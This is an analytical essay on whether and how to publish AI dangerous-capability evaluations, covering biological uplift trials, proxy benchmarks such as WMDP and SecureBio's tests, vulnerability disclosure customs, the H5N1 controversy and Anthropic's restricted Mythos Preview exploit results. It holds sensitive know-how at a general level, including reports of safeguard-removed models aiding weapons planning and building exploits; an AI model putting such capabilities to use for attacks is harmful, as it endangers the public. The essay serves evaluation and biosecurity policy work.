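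Later studies differed most from earlier ones on written plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It reports that those with Claude 4 models, with safeguards removed, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Gupta and colleagues ran a larger planning study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks.

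AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 28 percent on a hard test of virology troubleshooting with AI and 5 percent without it.

The laboratory results are harder to interpret. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 and found no benefit from AI, but it had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks. Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial and found no significant difference in how many novices finished, although those with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Some readers took the main result as confirmation that novices fail because they lack practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply.

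Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that interpretation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the trial's chat transcripts and participants' notebooks. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the bench work. The original paper recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that only about one in five could do the bench work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent.

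Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 percent figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, a policymaker who relied on the original explanation would have overestimated how much protection inexperience provides. Finding the error required transcripts and notebooks, which a few trusted research groups can examine, but the correction can be stated in one sentence.

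Some specialists now go further. A year after publishing the reassuring 2024 study, RAND published the opposite view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Both papers present expert arguments rather than trials, and Jia and colleagues work for SecureBio, which builds tests of this kind.

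Peppin and colleagues fairly described the evidence available in 2024, and their advice to study the whole chain from information to attack still holds. Their finding that chatbots add little to the internet is out of date for written plans and computer-based work. Whether it still holds for laboratory work is an open question, because the only large trial used models that are now more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, likewise finds that the benefit may be much larger for digital work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The novice trials provide little evidence about this group.

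### Tests that outsiders could not interpret

Developers could have settled some of this dispute sooner by explaining their tests. In June 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined what eight developers had published about biological risk. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for it.

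Question benchmarks with public descriptions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could interpret these benchmarks, but models already scored close to the maximum on most of them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that the developers gave too little detail about most of their remaining tests for readers to know what the tests measured.

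Their main example was Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the kind of trial the company later presented as evidence that AI helps. Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement over the internet group would mean significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25 percent, so the threshold was apparently 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100 percent. Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores.

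Ho and Berg accept that a developer may have good reason to keep its scoring guide private, because the guide could reveal which steps matter. They object when developers also leave out harmless facts, such as the range of scores, who did the red-teaming and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A worrying result can delay a product, so developers have an incentive to test lightly or report little. Without these facts, readers have to trust developers. The problem was widespread, and according to Gupta and colleagues, no model report had met all the criteria of the STREAM reporting standard.

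Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter protections, because nobody could rule out the danger. A reader can thus support a precaution without understanding the test behind it, but will find it much harder to decide when the precaution should end or whether a competitor that did not take it was reckless.

### Whom private briefings leave out

People who favour withholding can reply that officials don't need a public report, since developers can brief them in private. Private briefings work well for some purposes. Anthropic says it has benefited greatly from working with government AI institutes in the US and Britain, partly because governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions. But it also supports publishing the results of dangerous capability evaluations so that society can see what models can do.

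Biosecurity experts disagree about how far such openness should go. *Anonymous answers*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects 11 responses from experts in government, research and grantmaking. One worries that publicity could inspire attackers, and would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience. Another fears exciting stories more than facts, and thinks an honest account of the cost, the obstacles and the likelihood of getting caught would discourage a lone attacker. Several take a middle position and would share details with security officials but not the public.

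The sample is small and 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, so the answers cannot show which view is more common. They are more useful for identifying who misses out when information stays private. The clearest case is the staff of DNA companies, who are responsible for stopping dangerous orders but may not recognise them because, according to one expert, the US government tells them about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. Another, who works in government, can easily get sensitive findings to people who can act on them, but says academics struggle to. A third had met many young scientists who worried about misuse of their own research and did not know that anyone worked on the problem.

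Secrecy also makes it hard to correct the people who have the information. One expert says that a few people have gained a lot of influence in biosecurity by controlling sensitive information. Where this expert can check their reasoning, "their error rate is not low enough" to justify that much trust. Secrecy also hurts junior staff, who must set priorities without knowing in detail what they are trying to prevent.

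Advocates who cannot show their reasons have to ask officials to defer to them. Suppose they want a government to buy 80 million respirators at $500 each, a total of $40 billion. The purchase may be sensible if a certain kind of pandemic is likely enough and the respirators would stop it, but an official who hears no argument for either claim cannot compare the purchase with other uses of the money. A private briefing can inform that official, but it does not reach the legislators who must vote for the budget or the outside scientists who might notice that the respirators would fail.

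After researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, one expert publicised concerns because the danger was getting too little attention and reducing it required political action. The expert also thought that anyone skilled enough to exploit the research could already read the literature. These are good reasons to publicise that a danger exists, but they apply less to operational details that the literature does not contain.

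Governments and developers could brief more people privately, but secrets become harder to keep as the group grows. If each recipient has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a detail, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with 20 recipients and 87 percent with 200. Private channels therefore suit a small panel of reviewers or the developer repairing a filter. Anything that hundreds of hospitals or DNA companies need to know will probably become public, so evaluators should write it with public readers in mind.

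## Test questions that are safe to publish

Evaluators can publish a test in full if it contains nothing dangerous, but a test of hazardous knowledge would normally contain some of that knowledge. If evaluators ask a model for the key step in making a weapon and publish the correct answer so that others can grade responses, they reveal that step. They usually avoid this by using proxy questions, which are harmless but chosen because models that can answer them tend to have hazardous knowledge too.

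### What makes a good proxy

Models that have the hazardous ability must be more likely to answer a proxy question correctly than models that lack that ability, and neither the question nor its answer can give an attacker useful information. Publishing the question should leave Δp at about zero in the formula for added harm.

To see how to judge a test question, suppose a certain loaf of bread were dangerous and evaluators wanted to know whether a model could help someone bake it. They draft three questions and try them on bakers and on people who have never baked.

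| Draft question | Bakers who get it right | Others who get it right | What the answer teaches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes bread rise? | 99% | 95% | Nothing new | Drop: almost everyone knows it |
| A loaf rose for hours, then collapsed in the oven. What probably went wrong? | 80% | 35% | A common fault that any baking book covers | Keep |
| What quantities, temperature and times does this loaf need? | 90% | 2% | The recipe | Exclude: too revealing |

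The recipe question best separates bakers from other people, but evaluators can't publish it. Tests about real hazards have the same problem, because questions closer to the dangerous knowledge usually make better tests.

One correct answer about the collapsed loaf is weak evidence. If half of models have the skill, and the percentages in the table also hold for models, a correct answer raises the chance that a model has the skill from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.35), or about 70 percent. If the model gets eight out of ten such questions right, and the questions are independent, the chance is about 99 percent. Evaluators may therefore not need the recipe if they have enough good harmless questions.

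But the percentages may not hold for models. Someone who can explain why a loaf collapsed has usually baked bread, while a model may only have read about baking. So evaluators have to check a proxy on models as well as people.

### How researchers built WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is the best-documented set of proxy questions. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that existing tests of hazardous knowledge held back research on making models safer because they were private and covered only a few routes to harm. Their public alternative cost more than $200,000 to develop.

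Academics and technical consultants wrote multiple-choice questions about what an attacker might need to know, based on threat models that describe how an attacker would proceed. The cyber threat model had four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in. The question writers left some gaps on purpose. For example, they added no further material on how someone might release an agent that could cause a pandemic.

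Li and colleagues divided knowledge into general science, expert knowledge close to a hazard, and the hazardous knowledge itself. They took their questions from the second category. A question could cover a precursor or a single component of the hazardous knowledge, or a neighbouring topic.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts reviewed every question in those fields for sensitive information. Outside lawyers then helped assess whether publication complied with US export controls.

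Such a review can still miss sensitive questions. If two reviewers each independently spotted 80 percent of them, 4 percent would get past both, and more would if the reviewers tended to miss the same ones.

The first release came out in March 2024, and the team revised it in April. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, the team removed some cyber questions because they were too long. It also removed some biology questions on advice from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These were safe to publish but had too little potential for misuse, so they measured the wrong thing.

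| Field | First release | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cyber | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's account of its own tests, gives the final biology and chemistry figures. The cyber figure is the total minus those two.

Li and colleagues checked their public proxy questions against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models did about as well on the private biology questions as on the public ones. The researchers then used a new method to erase hazardous knowledge from both models. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and its score on the private questions fell similarly.

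This is only moderate support for the proxies. A score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The private questions also came from the same project as the proxies and had the same format, so a model that was good at multiple-choice biology would do well on both sets. The erasing was also crude enough to cut the model's score on a standard set of general virology questions from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, so it would probably have lowered both biology scores even if the proxies had little to do with the hazard.

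A low score is stronger evidence than a high one, as with the virology benchmark that McCaslin and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers. That made them safer to publish but weaker as a test, because the same papers were probably in the models' training data. For its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, described in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio instead asked 68 virologists for problems from their own laboratory work. The virologists had almost six years of research experience on average. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

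The virologists contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

Dropping the searchable questions made the test better at detecting expertise but harder to publish safely, because the answer key would now give readers tacit knowledge that novices lack and can't find by searching. SecureBio left out the material it considered too hazardous and points out that scientists use all the remaining techniques every day in beneficial research. One leaked question would therefore do little harm, but all 322 answers together would be a small troubleshooting manual.

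Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the virology test as private and WMDP as public. AI companies share the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, according to an Anthropic system card quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Keeping the questions private also makes a model less likely to be trained on them and memorise the answers.

Evaluators can keep a test private and still show readers what it is like. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports were generally poor at giving examples of test material. Publishing one harmless question, typical of the private ones in style and difficulty, would largely fix this.

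### Harmless stand-ins for laboratory work

Written questions cannot show whether someone can carry out a hazardous task. Evaluators can test this with a stand-in task, which requires the same skills but has a harmless product. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices practised the steps of making a virus on unrelated, low-risk materials. Meta applies the same idea to written tests. Its private high-risk tests cover either harmful biological agents or "intentional proxies" of them.

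Evaluators can publish more when they test stand-in tasks rather than dangerous ones. Hong and colleagues could give success rates for each task because the tasks involved ordinary laboratory skills. Reflection asked the novices in its planning trial to plan work on a real virus, so even the scoring guide could be hazardous. The guide had 14 items, but its designers deliberately left out several other key ones. A plan could therefore get full marks and still lack something essential, so the scores may overstate how close a participant came to a workable plan.

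Results from stand-ins may not carry over to the dangerous work, because the safer materials may be easier or harder to work with. The surest way to check would be to do the dangerous work as well, which stand-ins are meant to avoid.

### When proxies and real tasks disagree

A model can do well on proxies and badly on the work they represent. In November 2026 Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models. Beam came first on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider a weapons risk, though only one percentage point separated the top five models. Beam came eleventh on both tasks that required models to act as agents and complete biological work on a computer.

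The models' knowledge was also of little use to novices. Kimi K3 scored 60 percent on the pathogen test, where 31 percent was enough to beat the median human specialist. Yet in Reflection's planning trial, eight of the ten novices with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The proxy questions came from specialists, but the trial's participants had no scientific education, so they may not have known what to ask.

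In cyber tests, the proxy can even rank models in the wrong order. Meta tested four open-weight models on WMDP's cyber questions and on 40 practical hacking challenges. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the questions (70.5 percent) but solved the fewest challenges (seven), while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest (61.4 percent) but solved the most (11). Differences this small could be chance, but they give evaluators no reason to rank models' hacking skills by their scores on the questions. Amazon similarly found that Nova Premier knew more about cybersecurity in theory but was no greater risk in practical attacks.

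A high score may not even reflect knowledge, because a model can sometimes pick the right option using the kind of shortcut that helps students in multiple-choice exams. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, took precautions against such shortcuts when it used WMDP's biology questions.

The opposite error, a low score from a capable model, often comes from refusals. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted that Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90 percent of the questions on the pathogen test but had done better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. Those may have been easier, but a reader who saw only the overall score would wrongly conclude that Opus 4 knew almost nothing. Evaluators should report refusals separately. On WMDP's chemistry questions, Reflection avoided refusals by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the four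 answer letters, so the model never had to write a reply.

### What a set of harmless questions gives away

Li and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". Their reviewers judged questions one at a time, but pieces of information can reveal more together than separately, as Simonson argued about the milk paper. For example, the number of questions on each topic suggests how important the experts think that topic is. About 65 percent of the cyber questions in the first release concerned finding flaws and preparing attacks on them, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest stage. A beginner could learn from that where he most needs help, although he would probably find out soon after starting.

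Evaluators could hide their priorities by publishing equal numbers of questions on every topic and keeping the weights private. Those priorities are harder to hide in the names of tests. SecureBio's talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* described designing each test to measure one capability and combining tests into a suite that covers one route to an attack. Someone who read descriptions of every test in a suite could work out part of the route without seeing a question.

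In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) name the capabilities they most want evaluators to test, which are those that could lead to pandemics or other widespread harm. They consider it too vague to ask whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". As an illustration, they match obstacles that a US National Academies panel identified in 2018 with kinds of AI that might reduce them. An attacker could read the result as a list of problems and possible solutions.

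The list probably helps attackers very little. The panel's findings had been public for six years, and the obstacles are broad research problems that only a skilled group could work on. Evaluators have more to gain from it. Pannu and colleagues point out that the few published studies tested for different risks and made different assumptions about the threat. If nobody says which capabilities matter most, evaluators may test whichever are easiest. The case for publishing would be much weaker if the list named a specific step that no specialist could do until a new model made it easy.

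### What a saturated proxy can still show

A test is saturated when models score too well for it to distinguish much between them. WMDP was partly saturated from the start, since GPT-4 scored 82 percent on the biology questions in the original paper, though it scored 60 percent in chemistry and 52 percent in cyber. In Reflection's comparison of November 2026, the 13 open-weight models scored between 59 and 78 percent in chemistry.

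SecureBio's tests are harder, but models have outscored the human specialists on them too. The table gives the best result among the same 13 models.

| Test | Human specialists | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 version, text questions only | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Median below 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Median below 33% | 59.3% |
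| World-Class Biology | Mean below 14% | 47.9% |

These scores are more impressive than they look. On every test except World-Class Biology, which asks for written answers, a model must select all the correct statements from a list and none of the wrong ones. With five statements, there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

The leading closed models also do well. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored about 54 percent on the virology test and 68 percent on World-Class Biology, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

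Once a model outperforms most experts, comparing it with them can no longer show that it is safe, or how much more dangerous the next model will be. Such comparisons never measured how likely an attack was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the finding that one model outperformed 94 percent of experts at virology troubleshooting, but still describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk.

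A low score on a saturated test is still informative. If most capable models score about 75 percent and a new one scores 28, the new model either lacks the knowledge or is not showing it. Old public questions are therefore useful for testing safeguards that remove knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* used them this way to test the filtering of training data. For an open-weight model, the result holds only until somebody trains the model further. Li and colleagues found that further training restored the cyber knowledge they had erased.

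For the strongest models, evaluators need new proxies. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of a higher threshold for novel ones. Anthropic said this was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, agreed that the newer model probably fell short too. But it objected that the decision relied heavily on the judgment of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and called for new automated tests of the main bottlenecks "or their proxies".

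Such tests will be difficult to write, because evaluators must know the right answer to each proxy question. SecureBio has already found questions on which AI models consistently disagree with the experts' answer key. If the models are right, they lose points for correct answers. Evaluators may have to run an experiment to find out which answer is right.

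## Why biology and cyber evaluators publish differently

Evaluators who test AI models' hacking skills sometimes publish a complete attack that a model devised, once developers have fixed the flaw it exploited. Evaluators of biological skills almost never publish anything comparable, even after a long delay. Possible reasons are that software flaws are easier to fix, that attackers can check cyber information more easily, that the worst biological outcomes are more severe, that more defenders can act on cyber details, and that the two fields have different laws and customs. Those customs grew out of disputes unrelated to AI.

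### How the two customs arose

In the 1980s and 1990s, software companies often ignored private reports of security flaws or took years to act on them. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, which meant posting everything they knew about a flaw, sometimes including attack code, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Companies complained that this helped criminals attack customers before they could protect themselves.

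The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the developer a deadline and publishes after it passes, even if the developer has done nothing. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles such reports, set the deadline at 45 days. Google's research team Project Zero, founded in 2014, chose 90 days, which Anthropic now describes as the industry's longstanding convention. Google and Microsoft still quarrelled in 2015, according to Tech Brew, when Google stuck to its 90 days and published a flaw that Microsoft was about to fix. They were arguing only about when to publish.

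The best-known dispute over publishing in biology began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu, which does not spread easily between people, contagious in a laboratory mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in the United States and Japan, got a similar result with a different experiment. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

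Redaction could work only if there was a system for giving legitimate researchers the missing details. None existed, and experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 thought nobody could set one up quickly. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared with their methods by the end of June.

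The attempt at secrecy came too late to hide much, because Fouchier had already announced his result. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether scientists should have released information draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches specialists fear most. They advise researchers to consider such hazards before starting work. AI evaluators in biology can do this more easily than Fouchier could, because they choose the test and can decide in advance what to publish.

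### Whether defenders can fix the problem

Customers can install a software patch without knowing how the attack works, so they don't need the information attackers want. But in the H5N1 research, public health laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes to watch for in wild viruses, and critics feared that a malicious scientist would use those same changes.

Patching also makes cyber evidence safer to publish. An evaluator can show that a model found a real flaw, wait for the fix and then publish the details. Waiting would not make a model's design for a dangerous pathogen harmless.

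Exceptions within each field suggest that how easily a flaw can be fixed matters more than the field. The Microsoft team that studied DNA-screening software waited for a patch before going public, much as a software researcher would. Google made exceptions to its disclosure deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Chip makers could not simply replace the processors, and researchers kept the flaws private for about seven months.

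Software repairs, however, take longer than the custom allows for. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the dashboard's figures for May.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

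Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and developers patched about three. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 findings, but they confirmed 94 percent of those, so most of the backlog is probably real. Most of these flaws do not yet have the patch that would make them safe to publish.

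### Cheap checking and rediscovery

An attacker can test a claimed software flaw on his own copy of the program in minutes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, for the most common type of flaw they studied, a standard tool reliably separates real flaws from false alarms. They sent 112 such flaws to the developers of the Firefox browser, and all were real. A biological attacker would need laboratory experiments to test a method, so biology evaluators have more reason to withhold confirmation that it works.

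In cyber work, the ease of checking whether an attack works both strengthens and weakens the case for secrecy. It lets an attacker use a published detail immediately, but it also lets him find the flaw without any publication, by having a model search and test until something works. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The searches found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other problems.

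How long a flaw stays secret depends on how quickly others find it. If someone else has a 2 percent chance of finding it each month, the chance that it stays secret for three months is 0.98³, or about 94 percent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, the chance of three months' secrecy falls to 51 percent. These rates are invented, but Anthropic and Google both say that the real rate is rising.

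They have shortened their deadlines for this reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's team will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Google is moving gradually because software companies warned that a sudden change would make flaws public before they could fix them. Some also feared that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying.

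Google and Anthropic disagree about how long to wait after a patch exists before publishing a flaw's details. Google used to give customers 30 more days to install the patch, but Silvanovich argues that this wait is now pointless because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still wait 30 days. Its own evidence partly supports Google, since Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview building attacks from little more than a flaw's public identifier and the change that fixed it. But attackers with weaker models may not be able to do this, so the wait probably still gives some protection.

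### Severity works in opposite directions

The worst biological outcomes are far worse than those of a typical software flaw. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1 since 2003. The true death rate is probably lower than these figures imply, because mild cases often go unrecorded, but the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people even though its death rate was only about 2.5 percent.

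Whether more severe findings call for more secrecy depends on whether publication raises or lowers the chance of an attack. If a is the chance of an attack after publication, b is the chance without publication, and L is the loss from an attack, publication changes the expected loss by (a − b) × L. A larger L makes this change larger, but the sign of a − b determines whether the expected loss rises or falls.

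Suppose announcing a software flaw with a deadline leads to a quick repair, which cuts the chance of a damaging attack from 10 percent to 4 percent. This saves $6 million on average if the attack would cost $100 million, and $60 million if it would cost $1 billion. Now suppose publishing a biological method raises the chance of an attack from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent because no repair exists. The expected number of extra deaths is 0.01 if an attack would kill 100 people, and 1,000 if it would kill 10 million.

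The fields' policies fit this pattern. Anthropic's new deadlines are shorter for the most serious flaws, whereas Lewis and colleagues want a stronger justification for publishing the most serious biological findings. They think the worst realistic outcome in the botulinum toxin case was a new terror weapon. They compare this with a 2001 Australian study in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so a malicious version of that work might threaten civilisation.

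Google ignores severity when it sets deadlines. Silvanovich reasons that a flaw's severity affects the damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This works for her team, which reports only fairly serious flaws. It would work badly in biology, because a finding that could start a pandemic would get the same deadline as one that could make a few people ill.

### Defenders, law and custom

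The number of defenders who can use the details explains less of the difference in publishing than one might expect. Few laboratories could use the H5N1 methods, which should have made private sharing easy, but officials had no agreed way to decide who qualified. Software has far more defenders, and most need only the patch. The details of a flaw mainly help specialists who write rules for detecting attacks or look for the same mistake in other programs.

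Biology also has laws and customs that favour openness. A 1985 US directive said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. Lewis and colleagues add that funders increasingly require scientists to share data and that universities seldom give tenure for unpublished papers. The 2014 US rules on hazardous research covered only seven kinds of experiment on listed organisms and toxins, so they would not normally apply to a test of a chatbot's answers. Export controls can cover more, and the Dutch government tried to apply them to Fouchier's work. Most of the caution in biological evaluations is therefore voluntary.

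In software, the law increasingly supports coordinated disclosure. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a working disclosure policy and, since 11 September 2026, to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are exploiting. Coordinated disclosure was customary long before these rules, so they help preserve the difference between biology and cyber but did not create it.

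### The Claude Mythos Preview release

The contrast weakened on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access to look for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

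Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but published extensive details of its capabilities. In one test, Carlini and colleagues asked models to write attacks for flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed. The earlier Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. The report described the simple scaffold and explained several patched flaws and attacks in enough detail for a specialist to follow. No biology evaluator has published a model's most dangerous work in as much detail.

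More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld those. For some of them they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. By 2 November the public list had 7,349 entries. A hash proves only that Anthropic had the document by a certain date, so people cannot tell whether the flaw is real or serious until they can read the document.

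The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and in effect asked people to trust it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested such doubts against the public evidence in June. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. Part of the earlier disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview, as some published comparisons used an early version that was little better than GPT-5.5.

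Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Schneier may therefore be right about finding flaws, but there is strong evidence that the model was much better at exploiting them.

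Epoch reached these conclusions without seeing any unpatched flaw. To settle the remaining question, it mostly needed to know how many flaws each model finds on a given budget. Publishing that comparison would give attackers a rough idea of costs but no flaw to exploit.

Project Glasswing's partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, but in May Anthropic allowed them to share findings with outsiders. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared beyond the partners. In October Anthropic also opened its strongest models, with fewer blocks on cyber requests, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. Deciding who gets access, rather than what everyone may read, is closer to practice in biology than to ordinary software disclosure.

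### A study of flaws nobody had fixed

Cyber evaluators have begun to withhold more in research papers too. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on flaws in five pieces of software. The researchers had investigated four of the flaws themselves and constructed the fifth. Some were real flaws that they had reported privately and developers had not yet fixed. This let them test models on problems with no public solution to memorise.

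Attack scores were higher than repair scores on three of the five pieces of software, and lower on two. The researchers also compared three systems on 209 flaws that were already public:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The last model's advantage in repair was small enough to be due to chance. Heldt and colleagues also checked whether stopping one attack made the software safe. In 92 of 524 tests, or 18 percent, a different attack still worked after the original had failed. Many of these tests examined unfinished repairs, so the figure for finished patches could be quite different. But if a patch stops only the known attack, publishing the details may point attackers towards a related one that still works.

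Heldt and colleagues withheld the code, attack instructions, patches and records of what the agents did. They also replaced the names of the weakness types with group numbers so that readers could not guess where the flaws were. They released anonymised results and the scripts needed to recalculate their tables, and invited researchers to apply for controlled access to the rest.

Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic but not whether the researchers graded the attacks and repairs fairly. The attack and repair scores use different criteria, so a gap between them could partly reflect the grading. Outsiders are largely unable to check the grading in a biological uplift study with a private scoring guide, either. However, Heldt and colleagues tied their secrecy to the disclosure process, so much of the material could become public once developers fix the flaws. Their other reason for caution,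 that future models could learn the solutions from a published test, will last longer.

### Flaws that cannot be fixed quickly

Caution in biology is best explained by the lack of a quick fix for defenders, and some cyber findings have the same problem. Anthropic makes exceptions to its deadlines when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires changes to a shared technical standard. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 also have no quick fix. If a finding is a general technique that makes AI agents better at attacking many kinds of network, there is no developer to notify.

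As with biological findings, evaluators should withhold the method beyond the usual deadline if an attack would be severe and others are unlikely to find the method soon. The second condition is harder to meet. If replacing a type of hospital equipment takes two years, a method with a 2 percent monthly chance of rediscovery has a 62 percent chance of staying secret that long. At 20 percent a month, the chance is less than 1 percent, and hospitals that hadn't been warned would probably face attackers unprepared.

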